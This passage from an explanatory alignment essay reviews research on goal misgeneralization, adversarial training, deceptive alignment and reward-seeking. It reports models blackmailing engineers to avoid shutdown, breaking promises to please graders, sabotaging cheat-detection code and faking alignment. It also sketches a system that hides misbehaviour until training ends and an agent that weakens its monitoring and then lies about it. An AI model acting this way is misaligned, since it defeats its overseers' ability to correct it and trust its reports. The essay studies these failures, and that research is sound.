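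Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. So the examples don't have to cover every situation, as long as they include some that separate the intended goal from the alternatives.

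Someone still has to know which alternatives the examples need to separate. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. They call this a failure *if* the agent was meant to collect lines. The training examples didn't show whether colour or shape mattered, so the intention has to come from outside them.

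Without such guidance, the agent's preferences can depend on things the trainers never thought of as choices about goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find one coloured shape in a maze, or first one and then another, and then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs.

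Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what happened with the yellow line. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, swapping their order could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

### Searching for the cases that matter

If a few revealing cases can repair a system, it makes sense to look for them automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) studied this with a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

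Suppose finding the cheese is worth at most 1 point, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.02 points of the best possible, it may produce this mouse. In new mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, the mouse may earn almost nothing.

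The remedy is to add a program, called an adversary, that picks mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best score it could have earned. This shortfall is called regret. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with cheese elsewhere produce high regret, so the adversary keeps choosing them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within 0.02 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the mouse will be within 0.02 of the best average score on any mixture of the permitted mazes.

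In the experiments, ordinary training failed until about 10 per cent of levels were revealing in two games and about 1 per cent in a third. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the adversarial methods worked at 1 per cent. The strongest adversary worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

That adversary had an advantage because it had access to the best possible score for each level. When the same kind of adversary had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in one of the games. If the original set contained no revealing levels, the method worked only when the adversary could create some by editing other levels.

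The method also assumes that the designers can train on a revealing case once they find it, and that the reward is right in that case. The first assumption is reasonable for a maze, but harder to satisfy for an AI that might one day be able to copy itself to another computer, because letting it try may be unsafe and it may recognize that a simulation isn't real. The designers also have to write another specification, the set of permitted mazes, though describing what might happen may be easier than describing what people want.

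### A gap in a language model's training

Something similar happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in the models' safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the tests the models acted on their own and used tools. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

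Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations similar to those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant's responses also gave its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

They then tried examples that looked much less like the tests. In these, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material brought the rate down to about 1 per cent, as did 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate was 19 per cent.

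This helps training, because the trainers did not have to anticipate every temptation, but it also makes coverage harder to judge. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. Yet in situations very different from the tests, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the gap was closed. Models can also recognize tests, so a low score is weaker evidence than it looks.

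### Squiggles

Yudkowsky worried about gaps that nobody would notice by looking at the examples. In a comment on Zhu's FAQ, he argued that training a network to do X produces something that mostly does X but has "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical but make the network depart from what its trainers meant. For example, tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Yudkowsky didn't think any practical amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles.

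Squiggles matter more when a system compares many options. Suppose a learned judge wildly overrates one plan in 10,000. An assistant that considers only one plan will almost never encounter an overrated one, but an assistant that compares 100,000 plans will encounter about ten, and one of them will probably get the highest score.

Christiano replied that if a system's search produces strange inputs, the trainers should train it on those inputs and keep doing so as the inputs change. The system would make some mistakes, but most would be tolerable. He worried mainly about irreversible mistakes, such as a system dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. He hoped to train systems to stay well away from such actions, which wouldn't require them to match people's wishes exactly. Another participant doubted that this would work for something as big as preventing nuclear war, because many small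 decisions that are wrong in the same way can add up to a catastrophe.

In February 2018, Christiano described three ways to prevent catastrophic mistakes. The first was adversarial training, which he had already suggested in *Corrigibility*. He illustrated its limits by supposing that it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A day of testing would find 16 failures and a year would find 24. If a million copies of the system ran for a year and hit failures at the same rate, they would find 44.

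The second was verification, or proving that no input makes the system behave badly. But a proof needs a precise definition of bad behaviour, so someone must again write a specification. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition, though he acknowledged that this shifts the problem to the model.

The third was transparency, or looking inside the network. Christiano argued that a network can act intelligently only with machinery it also used in training. Machinery capable of clever sabotage should therefore be active during training, where people could look for it. But if they repeatedly train away the faults they find, they may select for faults that are hidden from them.

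Yudkowsky didn't expect a complicated scheme to work on the first try, or even the tenth, with only six months to stabilize it. He pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't tell from real ones. He argued that if Christiano were right, these would have worked the first time. Christiano replied that, according to their inventor, they had worked on the night he thought of them.

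Christiano said his methods didn't need to work the first time, because researchers could practise on smaller systems whose failures wouldn't be catastrophic. That should help with failures that small and large systems share, but less with failures that require abilities the small systems lack.

### What adversarial training did for a Go program

Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably make image classifiers robust to small changes, given enough data and a large enough network, and he asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite. Researchers have since tried adversarial training on several kinds of system. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), for example, describes a tool that helped people find failures in a filter meant to keep injuries out of generated stories.

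Go provides a cleaner test because its rules determine the winner without error. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, but researchers trained an attacker that could beat it by creating ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, and it gradually became immune to that attacker. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attacker, after further training of its own, won 47 per cent of 400 games against an improved KataGo that examined about 4,000 possibilities per move. When KataGo examined 100,000, the attacker won 17.5 per cent of 40 games.

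Later versions of KataGo had more than twice as much of this adversarial training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new attacker that repeatedly got one of them to give away two stones and won 91 per cent of games against it. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched for longer.

These results favour Yudkowsky's expectation that fixing one squiggle leaves others. They don't refute Christiano's guess, which assumed enough data and capacity. Only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's practice games started from positions of this kind, and the 2022 researchers thought that much more adversarial training might make it impractical to exploit. A Go program can lose games without serious harm while its developers look for the next weakness, but Christiano's approach requires finding the catastrophic mistakes before the system makes them in the world.

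### Why random checks miss rare failures

Random checks show only what usually happens, so they can miss rare failures that an adversary would look for. In a memo that MIRI published, Yudkowsky calculates that a dishonest imitator that puts one millionth of its probability on harmful messages has to go through about seven million checks against a real person before the odds against it reach 1,000 to 1.

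Yudkowsky imagined a bureaucracy that exchanges a quadrillion messages, a billion of which an attacker could usefully corrupt. With one chance in a million of corrupting each of those billion, the imitator would still corrupt about a thousand. He also pointed out that among a million imitators, some could gain an advantage by making lopsided bets about what the person will write. He therefore doubled the requirement to 14 million checks, which gives odds of about 1.2 million to 1.

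He suspected that each bad imitator might need its own 14 million checks, which would mean 14 trillion checks for a million bad imitators. Christiano thought a small, fixed number each could be enough. That would still require at least a million checks, but he didn't think needing a million people would rule out the plan. He gave no method for getting the number so low.

Testing a random sample of the imitator's own messages would not solve the problem either. If one message in a million is harmful, a random sample of a million has a 37 per cent chance of containing no harmful messages.

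### What a person's behaviour can't settle

More or better-chosen examples could at least help with the problems described so far. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a problem that would remain even if an AI knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation.

The AI is trying to work out what the person wants. It has to explain the person's behaviour using a reward function R, which describes what they want, and a planner p, which describes how they turn wants into actions. An explanation fits if p(R) gives the observed behaviour. Suppose someone who has resolved to give up caffeine pours a cup of regular coffee. All these explanations fit:

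| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Coffee | Sensibly |
| To stay off caffeine | By giving in to temptation |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore wants |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| To avoid everything they do | By always picking the worst option |

Each explanation can be extended to fit everything else the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects them. If the AI picks the wrong explanation, it could work hard to bring about what the person most wants to avoid.

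Choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish someone who sensibly pursues coffee from someone who hates coffee and always chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation that fits has to contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so a program that just stores the behaviour and calls it a habit is about as short as any of them. Reversing both the wants and the planner, which turns the coffee lover into the coffee hater, also adds almost nothing to the length.

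The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to include details of human error. These might include why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally, as a conjecture. Their results about simplicity also depend on a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that gives the right answer a very short name.

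The result applies to an AI that infers what people want from what they do. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, only has to predict how Hugh would rate an action. A rating is a kind of behaviour, and the theorem doesn't rule out predicting it perfectly. But Arthur will act on ratings that reflect Hugh's vanity as readily as on those that reflect his considered judgment. To correct for the vanity, someone has to decide which ratings are mistakes, and they can't tell from Hugh's behaviour alone.

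### Where the extra assumptions come from

Observation alone can't supply assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing well. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. A common one is that people usually choose the better option and that their mistakes are random. This works badly when mistakes are systematic. If someone breaks the same resolution every morning, an AI using this assumption becomes more confident each day that they never meant it.

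Researchers have tried other assumptions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines how much can be inferred from the behaviour of people whose preferences change as a reward gets closer, like someone who rejects coffee in the evening and wants it in the morning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour determines rewards exactly if the designers know a way of acting that has an expected reward of zero in every situation. They might assume this about doing nothing, but the assumption is false if the building is on fire. The method also still needs an account of how people turn wants into choices.

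People can judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions. An AI might learn these assumptions from examples of such judgments, without anyone writing a theory of human error. The designers would still have to decide to treat the judgments as evidence of what people want, and choose whose judgments to use when people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, and that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

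Written explanations can also supply assumptions that examples leave out. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on documents explaining different values, then trained both on identical conversations expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. The model trained on the affordability documents later preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American political positions.

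The same method also reduced more serious misbehaviour. On tests where a model could harm people to avoid being replaced, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training on example conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48 and 14 per cent respectively.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the document. With a short list of rules, one model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20 per cent of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12 per cent, and explaining the reasons for the original rules reduced it to 2 per cent.

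With enough examples that included written-out reasoning, training one model without the documents eventually worked about as well. But the researchers had designed those examples to follow the same document, so someone had still written down the principles the examples were meant to convey.

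## What does the trained system end up trying to do?

Behaviour can't settle what a person or an AI wants. An AI that brings the right coffee a thousand times may be trying to give people what they asked for, trying to earn a high rating, or following a habit that happens to end with the right cup. Training scores what the AI does, so it can favour one of these motives over another only when they lead to different actions. This is the motivation problem, and it remains even after the AI has learned to interpret every request correctly.

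Yudkowsky thought Christiano kept skipping this question. In a comment on Zhu's FAQ, he complained that Christiano repeatedly reasoned "We train for X and get X". His counterexample was human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive fitness, which is roughly how many copies of an animal's genes it and its relatives pass on. But selection produced people who want sugar, sex and the good opinion of their friends, because wanting these things used to go with leaving descendants. When contraception separated sex from having children, people still wanted sex but had smaller families. Even biologists who can explain inclusive fitness don't try to have as many children as possible.

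Christiano had used the same example that April, when he wrote in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* that equating a system's incentives with its training objective "seems to be a mistake". So the two agreed that there was a gap, but disagreed about whether the plan depended on its being small. Christiano replied that he wasn't counting on an AI trained to behave well in one situation to go on behaving well in a new one. He wanted an AI that behaved well on every input, and asked how much bigger a network would have to be to manage that in addition to doing its job. That answers the objection, but it requires somebody to find the inputs that make the AI behave badly in advance, or prove that there are none.

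Another participant in the thread doubted that anybody could. They imagined a system that spends 99 per cent of its thinking on doing what a helpful system would do, and 1 per cent on working out whether it is still in training, so that it can act differently once it isn't. Realistic tests make this harder to work out, but a cautious system can keep waiting. Christiano answered that testers need only be much more likely to find a bad input than the system is to meet one in use, and that they can make failures easier to trigger in testing than in use. For example, they could set the network's internal activity directly instead of building a convincing fake situation, or count anything remotely suspicious as a failure. These proposals still depend on a search, and he granted that they fail if the tools can't detect the system working out whether it is in training.

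The evolution analogy also has a weakness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that natural selection couldn't have aimed human motives at inclusive fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model learns concepts such as helpfulness and honesty from human writing before anyone trains it to act on them. Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives, though a model can have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it. But the same writing also contains a great deal about exams, inspectors and how to satisfy them, so the model also starts out with a concept of pleasing a grader.

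### A search that finds another searcher

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave the objection its standard form. Training searches a network's possible settings for ones that score well. The network it finds may sometimes itself search, comparing several courses of action and picking the best by some standard of its own. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer, its standard the mesa-objective, and the standard training uses to score networks the base objective. "Outer alignment" is the problem of making the base objective match what people want, and "inner alignment" is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

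One of their examples is a robot trained to leave as little dust as possible in a room. It might instead learn the goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. As long as the only dust is on the floor, the robot cleans well. But if it comes across a potted plant, it may tip out the soil and vacuum it up.

The main worry in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is a network whose objective differs from the base objective and that can represent this difference. It might behave well in training so that training leaves its objective alone, which the paper calls deceptive alignment. The paper gives three conditions for this: the network's objective must extend beyond the current round of training, the network must model training as selecting for a particular objective, and it must predict that the threat of modification will eventually end.

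An AI that wanted only to choose the action Hugh would rate highest right now would not meet the first condition, because it would have no long-term objective to protect. This is part of the appeal of approval-directed agents. But it depends on the assumption that training an AI to choose such actions produces one that wants to choose them, and the objection is to that assumption.

### A grader that is right 98 per cent of the time

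Suppose an AI does 1,000 tasks, and a grader rewards what the user meant on 980 of them. On the other 20, the grader rewards something else, perhaps because a wrong answer looks right. An AI that always does what the user meant scores 980, while an AI that always does what the grader will reward scores 1,000, so training favours the second.

How fast it does so depends on how often the grader is wrong. In the simplest model of selection, each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to the reward it earns. Suppose 1 per cent of the AI's attempts initially aim to please the grader and the rest aim to serve the user. If the grader is wrong 20 times in 1,000, each round multiplies the odds of a grader-pleasing attempt by 1,000/980, or about 1.02.

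| Grader's mistakes in 1,000 tasks | Score for serving the user | Score for pleasing the grader | Rounds until half of all attempts aim to please the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 1,000 | about 230 |
| 2 | 998 | 1,000 | about 2,300 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | never |

A grader that makes a tenth as many mistakes slows the change tenfold, which may be enough if training stops before the change has gone too far. With a perfect grader, the two motives earn equal reward, so their odds stay where they began, however many examples are used. That is a good result if 99 per cent of attempts began with the aim of serving the user, but if only half did, the share stays at half. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses a fuller version of this picture called the behavioral selection model, in which the likelihood of a pattern of thought depends on both the reward it leads to and how likely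 it was beforehand.

So better oversight can remove the pressure toward the wrong motive, but pressure toward the right one has to come from somewhere else, such as what the model learned before or how the training presents the task.

The fix for the game-playing agent that ran past its coin doesn't work here either. Its trainers could move the coin so that "get the coin" and "go right" earned different rewards. Here, any new case needs a score, and whatever produces the score is the grader. An AI that predicts the grader correctly will get full marks on every new case. It loses marks only when it predicts the grader wrongly, and it may learn from that to predict the grader better. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give this as a reason why more varied training might fail to remove reward-seeking. They also found a way to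 detect reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models now learn much of their programming skill through reinforcement learning in which an automated grader tests their code and assigns the reward. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model acts like one that serves the user when both believe the grader rewards what the user wants, but the two should act differently when they believe it rewards something else.

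Telling the model that graders and users disagree doesn't work well, because it may not believe the claim or may treat it as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. So the researchers trained the belief into the model with thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and transcripts. One copy of the model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed a model acting on it, so imitation couldn't explain the result. If the first copy writes many more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader.

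The documents had to describe what both parties wanted, because in early trials that gave only one party's preference, the models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. As a check, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each model was trained to please each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, which the researchers attributed to weaker training of that model.

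They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken at different points in a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later snapshots sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their preferences among those three hardly changed. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

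In the more telling test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other the preferences were swapped.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
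|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by about 68 in the late one. The 87 per cent was close to the late snapshot's rate before it had seen any of the documents. So learning that the company's leaders insisted on honesty made little difference to its behaviour, as long as it also learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task. In one transcript it recalled the leadership's rule, reasoned that the grader would fail an honest refusal, made the promise and broke it. The model already understood what its developers wanted, so a better account of their intent would have given it no new information.

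These snapshots never reached the public, and the beliefs were artificial. The result may also depend on the details of the training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the independent researcher vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues, however, did find the effect in two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, one model's average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The other model cheated less thoroughly, and its shift rose from 2 to 15. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce reward-seeking, but nobody has shown that it always will.

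Newer models show signs of this too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 increasingly distinguishes internally, over the course of training, between tasks that are easier and harder to cheat on. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, so attention to the grader had been increasing its reward.

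The measurement can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that is protecting some other goal, as in deceptive alignment. Both would look the same while a grader is present. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same researchers' shorter account, adds that even a model trained under a perfect grader could go wrong when nobody is grading or when the grader no longer has any power over it.

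### Why varied training may favour pleasing the grader

A motive can spread through training without anyone rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated learner. The reward depended only on how good an action was, but the researchers correlated an irrelevant trait with good actions. The trait became more common during training, and it became rarer when they correlated it with bad actions instead. The Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait in a population, closely predicted these changes. A trait that appeared in none of the learner's attempts could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

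This explains how grader-pleasing could spread once it has an advantage. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, looks at where the advantage might come from even if every score is correct. For example, an AI training on a thousand kinds of task can learn a local trick for each kind, or it can ask itself what the grader will check and work back from that. It doesn't practice a trick for sorting spreadsheets when it solves a chess puzzle, but it can practice working out what the grader will check on every task, so that skill may improve faster than any of the tricks and overtake them. In the model, the rarer this kind of reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks have to be before it takes over, but with enough variety it usually does.

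The essay's author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. One is that when an AI gets better at a task without thinking about the grader, it gets no better at that task when it does think about the grader. A reader also objected that arithmetic is useful across many tasks, yet nobody would call it reward-seeking. One could add that asking what the user meant is useful in every task, and that a language model has had plenty of practice at it before reinforcement learning begins. The argument gives a reason to expect general motives to beat narrow habits, but it doesn't show which general motive will win. The grader's 20 mistakes in 1,000 may decide that.

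By December 2026, this line of work had a more formal version in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each one. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. Such measurements could test the suggestion in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Variety was the remedy for agents that learned the wrong goal from too narrow a set of examples. If the suggestion is right, that remedy may replace a crude mistake, such as always running right, with one that no example exposes.

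Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* offers some reassurance about the worst case, a system that seeks reward only as a means to some hidden long-term goal. Such a system needs an extra reasoning step to check whether seeking reward is still the best way to reach that goal. If the system never uses that step during training, the step might fade or never develop. The AI would then just be trying to score well. It would have no hidden plan, but it still wouldn't be trying to do what its operator wants.

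### The same actions with different reasons

If the examples don't determine which motive the model learns, something else about the training must. Several experiments since 2025 have kept the model's actions the same and changed the reason the training suggested for them.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes some of the harmful answers, such as advising a bored user to try expired medicines and naming Hitler as a favourite historical figure.

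Betley and colleagues also ran a version in which the user asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. A grader that checked only the code could not have distinguished the two sets of examples. But the assistant was betraying the user in the original version and helping the user in this one, and the model seems to have learned which kind of assistant it was.

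Anthropic found something similar with reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score through a loophole, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the task. The researchers gave a model documents about such loopholes, then trained it on real programming tasks they knew could be exploited. As the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests for other misconduct worsened. It reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims. In 12 per cent of attempts at one test, it sabotaged research code meant to detect cheating. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked on its own with tools.

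The researchers made a small change to the training prompt, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting and would help them understand their tasks. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model trained with this technique, known as inoculation prompting, can still carry over unwanted habits. Even so, the result shows that trainers can influence a model's motive without improving the grader.

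They can also spoil one without making a single grading error. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes how:

1. The researchers asked a model to solve programming problems, with an instruction that encouraged it to exploit faulty tests.
2. They threw out every solution that did exploit them and kept the honest ones.
3. They trained the model on the honest solutions, along with the reasoning that led to them, after removing the instruction.

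After training, the model cheated more often on new problems from the same collection as the training problems. The answers it learned from were all honest, but the reasoning before them included more thought about the possibility of cheating than usual, and training reinforced that reasoning too. In the 980 and 1,000 example, the tie under a perfect grader may not last, because training reinforces whatever the model was thinking on the way to a correct answer, including thoughts about the grader.

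Not all misconduct spreads so far. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating, and nicknamed it Hacker Opus. It cheated on all kinds of graded tasks, but when ordinary users asked for help with something terrible, it refused as reliably as the normal model. The researchers could get it to misbehave on such requests only by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. That is better than general hostility, but it is also what one would expect from a model that seeks reward when it thinks it is being scored, and a user's instructions can unintentionally look a lot like a graded task.

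### Evidence that models do what people mean

Failures like these attract attention partly because they are exceptions. A language model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may respond to a request by just continuing the text, perhaps with more requests. In 2022, OpenAI trained its GPT-3 models on people's demonstrations and ratings, and raters preferred the answers of one trained model to those of a model over a hundred times larger without this training. The trained models also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although the training contained very few of either. They had evidently learned something more like "do what is requested" than a list of approved answers.

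Carlsmith thinks that people who worry about alignment often treat a model's strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but overlook that good behaviour in other new situations is evidence that it is easier. Most people who use these models every day see far more good behaviour than strange behaviour. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* cites the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who works with two models that are notorious for cheating on benchmarks. Nostalgebraist has found them overconfident and prone to clickbait phrasing, but has never caught either of them in an elaborate deception. On this account, habits like the phrasing carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate cheating remains confined to settings where it is rewarded.

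Small changes in training can also improve behaviour well beyond the cases they cover. OpenAI added a small amount of data rewarding traits such as honesty, fairness and openness about reasoning to an otherwise ordinary course of reinforcement learning. It compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of training but none of this data. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* reports that the model trained with the added data did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, which covered deception, flattery and reward hacking, among other things. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests unrelated to health, and training without any health or science data improved results on the health tests. The traits also held up better against hostile prompts or further training meant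 to undo them.

Here good behavior spread from a few examples, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues saw. This supports the view that a model can learn a general disposition from a limited set of cases. It doesn't show which disposition the model learned, because a model disposed to please its grader would do well on many of the same tests. Running the promise-keeping experiment on the model with the added traits would test this directly, but nobody has yet published a version that does so. A similar doubt applies to teaching a model the reasons for its values before showing it examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* reports that the researchers behind that method have not tested whether its benefits survive strong pressure from reinforcement learning.

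### Do the motives have to be right?

Carlsmith accepts much of the pessimists' picture. He grants that the motives of current models may well be tangled, and stranger than their behaviour suggests. The question is then how much strangeness people can tolerate. Image classifiers are a useful comparison. They can be fooled by specially altered pictures, so they clearly don't recognize cats the way people do, but they are reliable enough for many practical uses, including on pictures unlike those they were trained on.

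Carlsmith thinks that whether a strange motive is tolerable depends on what it is about. If an AI is going to reshape the whole future according to its own idea of a good outcome, even a slight error in that idea could be disastrous, and Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should build such an AI. Developers should aim instead for an AI that follows instructions, refuses to seize power, and judges its actions by what they are as well as by their consequences. A person who won't lie, for example, asks whether this statement is a lie, and doesn't tell one now to avoid telling five later. An AI's notion of "lie" could differ from ours in unusual cases and still rule out every lie that matters in the work it actually does.

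Carlsmith raises two difficulties with this. First, companies want AI systems that pursue long-term results, such as making money, and a rule against breaking the law gets in the way of that. Second, a capable system may find a plan that is just as harmful but that its rule doesn't quite cover. The stranger its version of the rule, the harder it is for people to guess where the gaps are. Carlsmith's other protection is to limit what the AI can do, so that its motives don't have to withstand every temptation. That seems a reasonable hope for AI systems that are useful but not yet overwhelmingly powerful. But Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives to turn down chances to take control.

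A reward-seeker is an especially hard case for this argument, because its motive is more than slightly off, and not only in unusual situations. It follows the rule against lying only while it believes somebody is rewarding honesty, and the late snapshot of o3 broke its promise in an ordinary programming task. But if a model's restraint doesn't depend on reward, Carlsmith's tolerance for strangeness is plausible, and the good behaviour that most users see every day counts in its favour. The whole argument therefore depends on finding out which kind of model one has, by reading its internal activity or changing its beliefs.

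An agent's behavior may not show what it is trying to do. Suppose an agent takes a routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring meant to keep it safe, then falsely denies having done so. It may have misread what the instruction allowed, which would be a failure of interpretation like fetching the wrong drink. Or it may have understood the instruction and cared more about finishing its task. The false denial points toward the second explanation because it suggests the agent knew the truth would be unwelcome, but models also give false accounts of their actions when they have nothing to gain. As with Dai's case of the hacked bank, a plain warning should stop an agent that had only misread its instructions, but it should also stop an agent that cares about its score whenever that agent expects someone to check.

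## Does a system that accepts correction repair its own misunderstandings?

All the gaps described so far can leave an AI partly wrong about what people want. Christiano's main answer is that the AI can start out wrong, provided it wants to be corrected. An AI that wrongly thinks its user prefers apples to oranges can still know that the user would want it to find out. So it asks, learns from the answer and lets people modify it, which reduces the error.

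*Corrigibility* contrasts a corrigible AI, in Christiano's broad sense, with one that pursues whatever values it happens to have. The latter will build successors that share its values, including any distortion in them, so the distortion persists or grows. It may accept correction while that serves its own ends, but even a slight difference between its values and its overseer's can make them adversaries. A corrigible AI tries to give its successors the overseer's preferences. It knows these only approximately, but it also knows the overseer would like that approximation to improve.

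Christiano compared the first AI to someone on a balance beam, who falls at any slip, and the second to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead back to the path. He called the range of acceptable starting points a "broad basin of attraction". He admitted that this was a simplification, since some small changes to a mind would still send it out of the basin. Designers therefore have to choose a kind of system whose likely errors stay inside. If they can, they need to worry only about failures large enough to throw the system out. He hoped this would also keep small distortions from accumulating in the induction over AI generations.

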